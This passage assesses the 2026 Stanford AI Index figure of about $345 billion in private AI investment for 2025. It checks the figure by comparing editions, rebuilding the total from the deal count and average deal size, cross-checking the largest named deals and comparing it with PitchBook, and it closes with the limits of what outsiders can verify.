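**Other editions.** No later edition exists yet, so the best guide is how the previous year's figure changed between editions. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2025) gives corporate investment for 2024 as $252.3 billion, and the 2026 edition gives $253.0 billion. The whole $0.69 billion increase is in private investment, which rose by 0.5%, while the number of private deals rose from 3,526 to 3,538. Based on the cumulative totals by country, about $0.47 billion of the increase went to the United States, $0.11 billion to France and $0.10 billion to China. A similar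 percentage revision would change the 2025 figure by only $1.6 billion, though a single year is weak evidence.

The 2025 edition puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion for 2024, and the 2026 edition puts it at $170.9 billion for 2025. That is a rise of about 400%, but the 2026 edition describes it as "over 200%". If the rise was only a little over 200%, the 2024 figure must have been revised to nearly $57 billion. That could happen if companies have since added "generative AI" to their descriptions, or the wording may be loose. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, so a reader can check whether the figure was revised.

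The AI Index publishes enough data to partly rebuild its total for private investment. It reports 5,505 private deals in 2025, 324 of them with no disclosed amount, and an average deal size of $66.52 million.

(5,505 − 324) × $66.52 million = $344.6 billion

This matches the published total, allowing for rounding. The match shows that the figures are consistent with each other and that the total includes nothing for the 324 undisclosed deals. If those deals averaged $10 million, they would add about $3 billion, or 1%, to the total.

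Open sources can confirm some of the deals. The AI Index counts 28 deals of more than $1 billion, and its timeline of the year names four: OpenAI ($40 billion), Anthropic ($13 billion), Anysphere ($2.3 billion) and Thinking Machines Lab ($2 billion). These four add up to $57.3 billion, or 17% of the total, and a reader can look up each one in a company announcement or a news report. Deals this large rarely stay secret, so finding the other 24 would take a few hours and would probably cover a large part of the total.

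PitchBook is the natural independent source for checking Quid's total. For 2024, Quid's total was about 15% higher than PitchBook's. If the percentage difference is the same for 2025, PitchBook's total should be around $300 billion. A much lower number would be a reason to compare how each vendor treated the largest deals, starting with OpenAI's.

Nobody outside Quid and its customers can see how many of the companies really work on AI, how much of the money is debt, or whether the total includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Checking the arithmetic can't reveal these problems, because a wrongly included company would raise the total and the average together. A writer could still use the figure by describing it as "about $345 billion in disclosed private investment in companies that Quid classes as AI, according to the 2026 AI Index".
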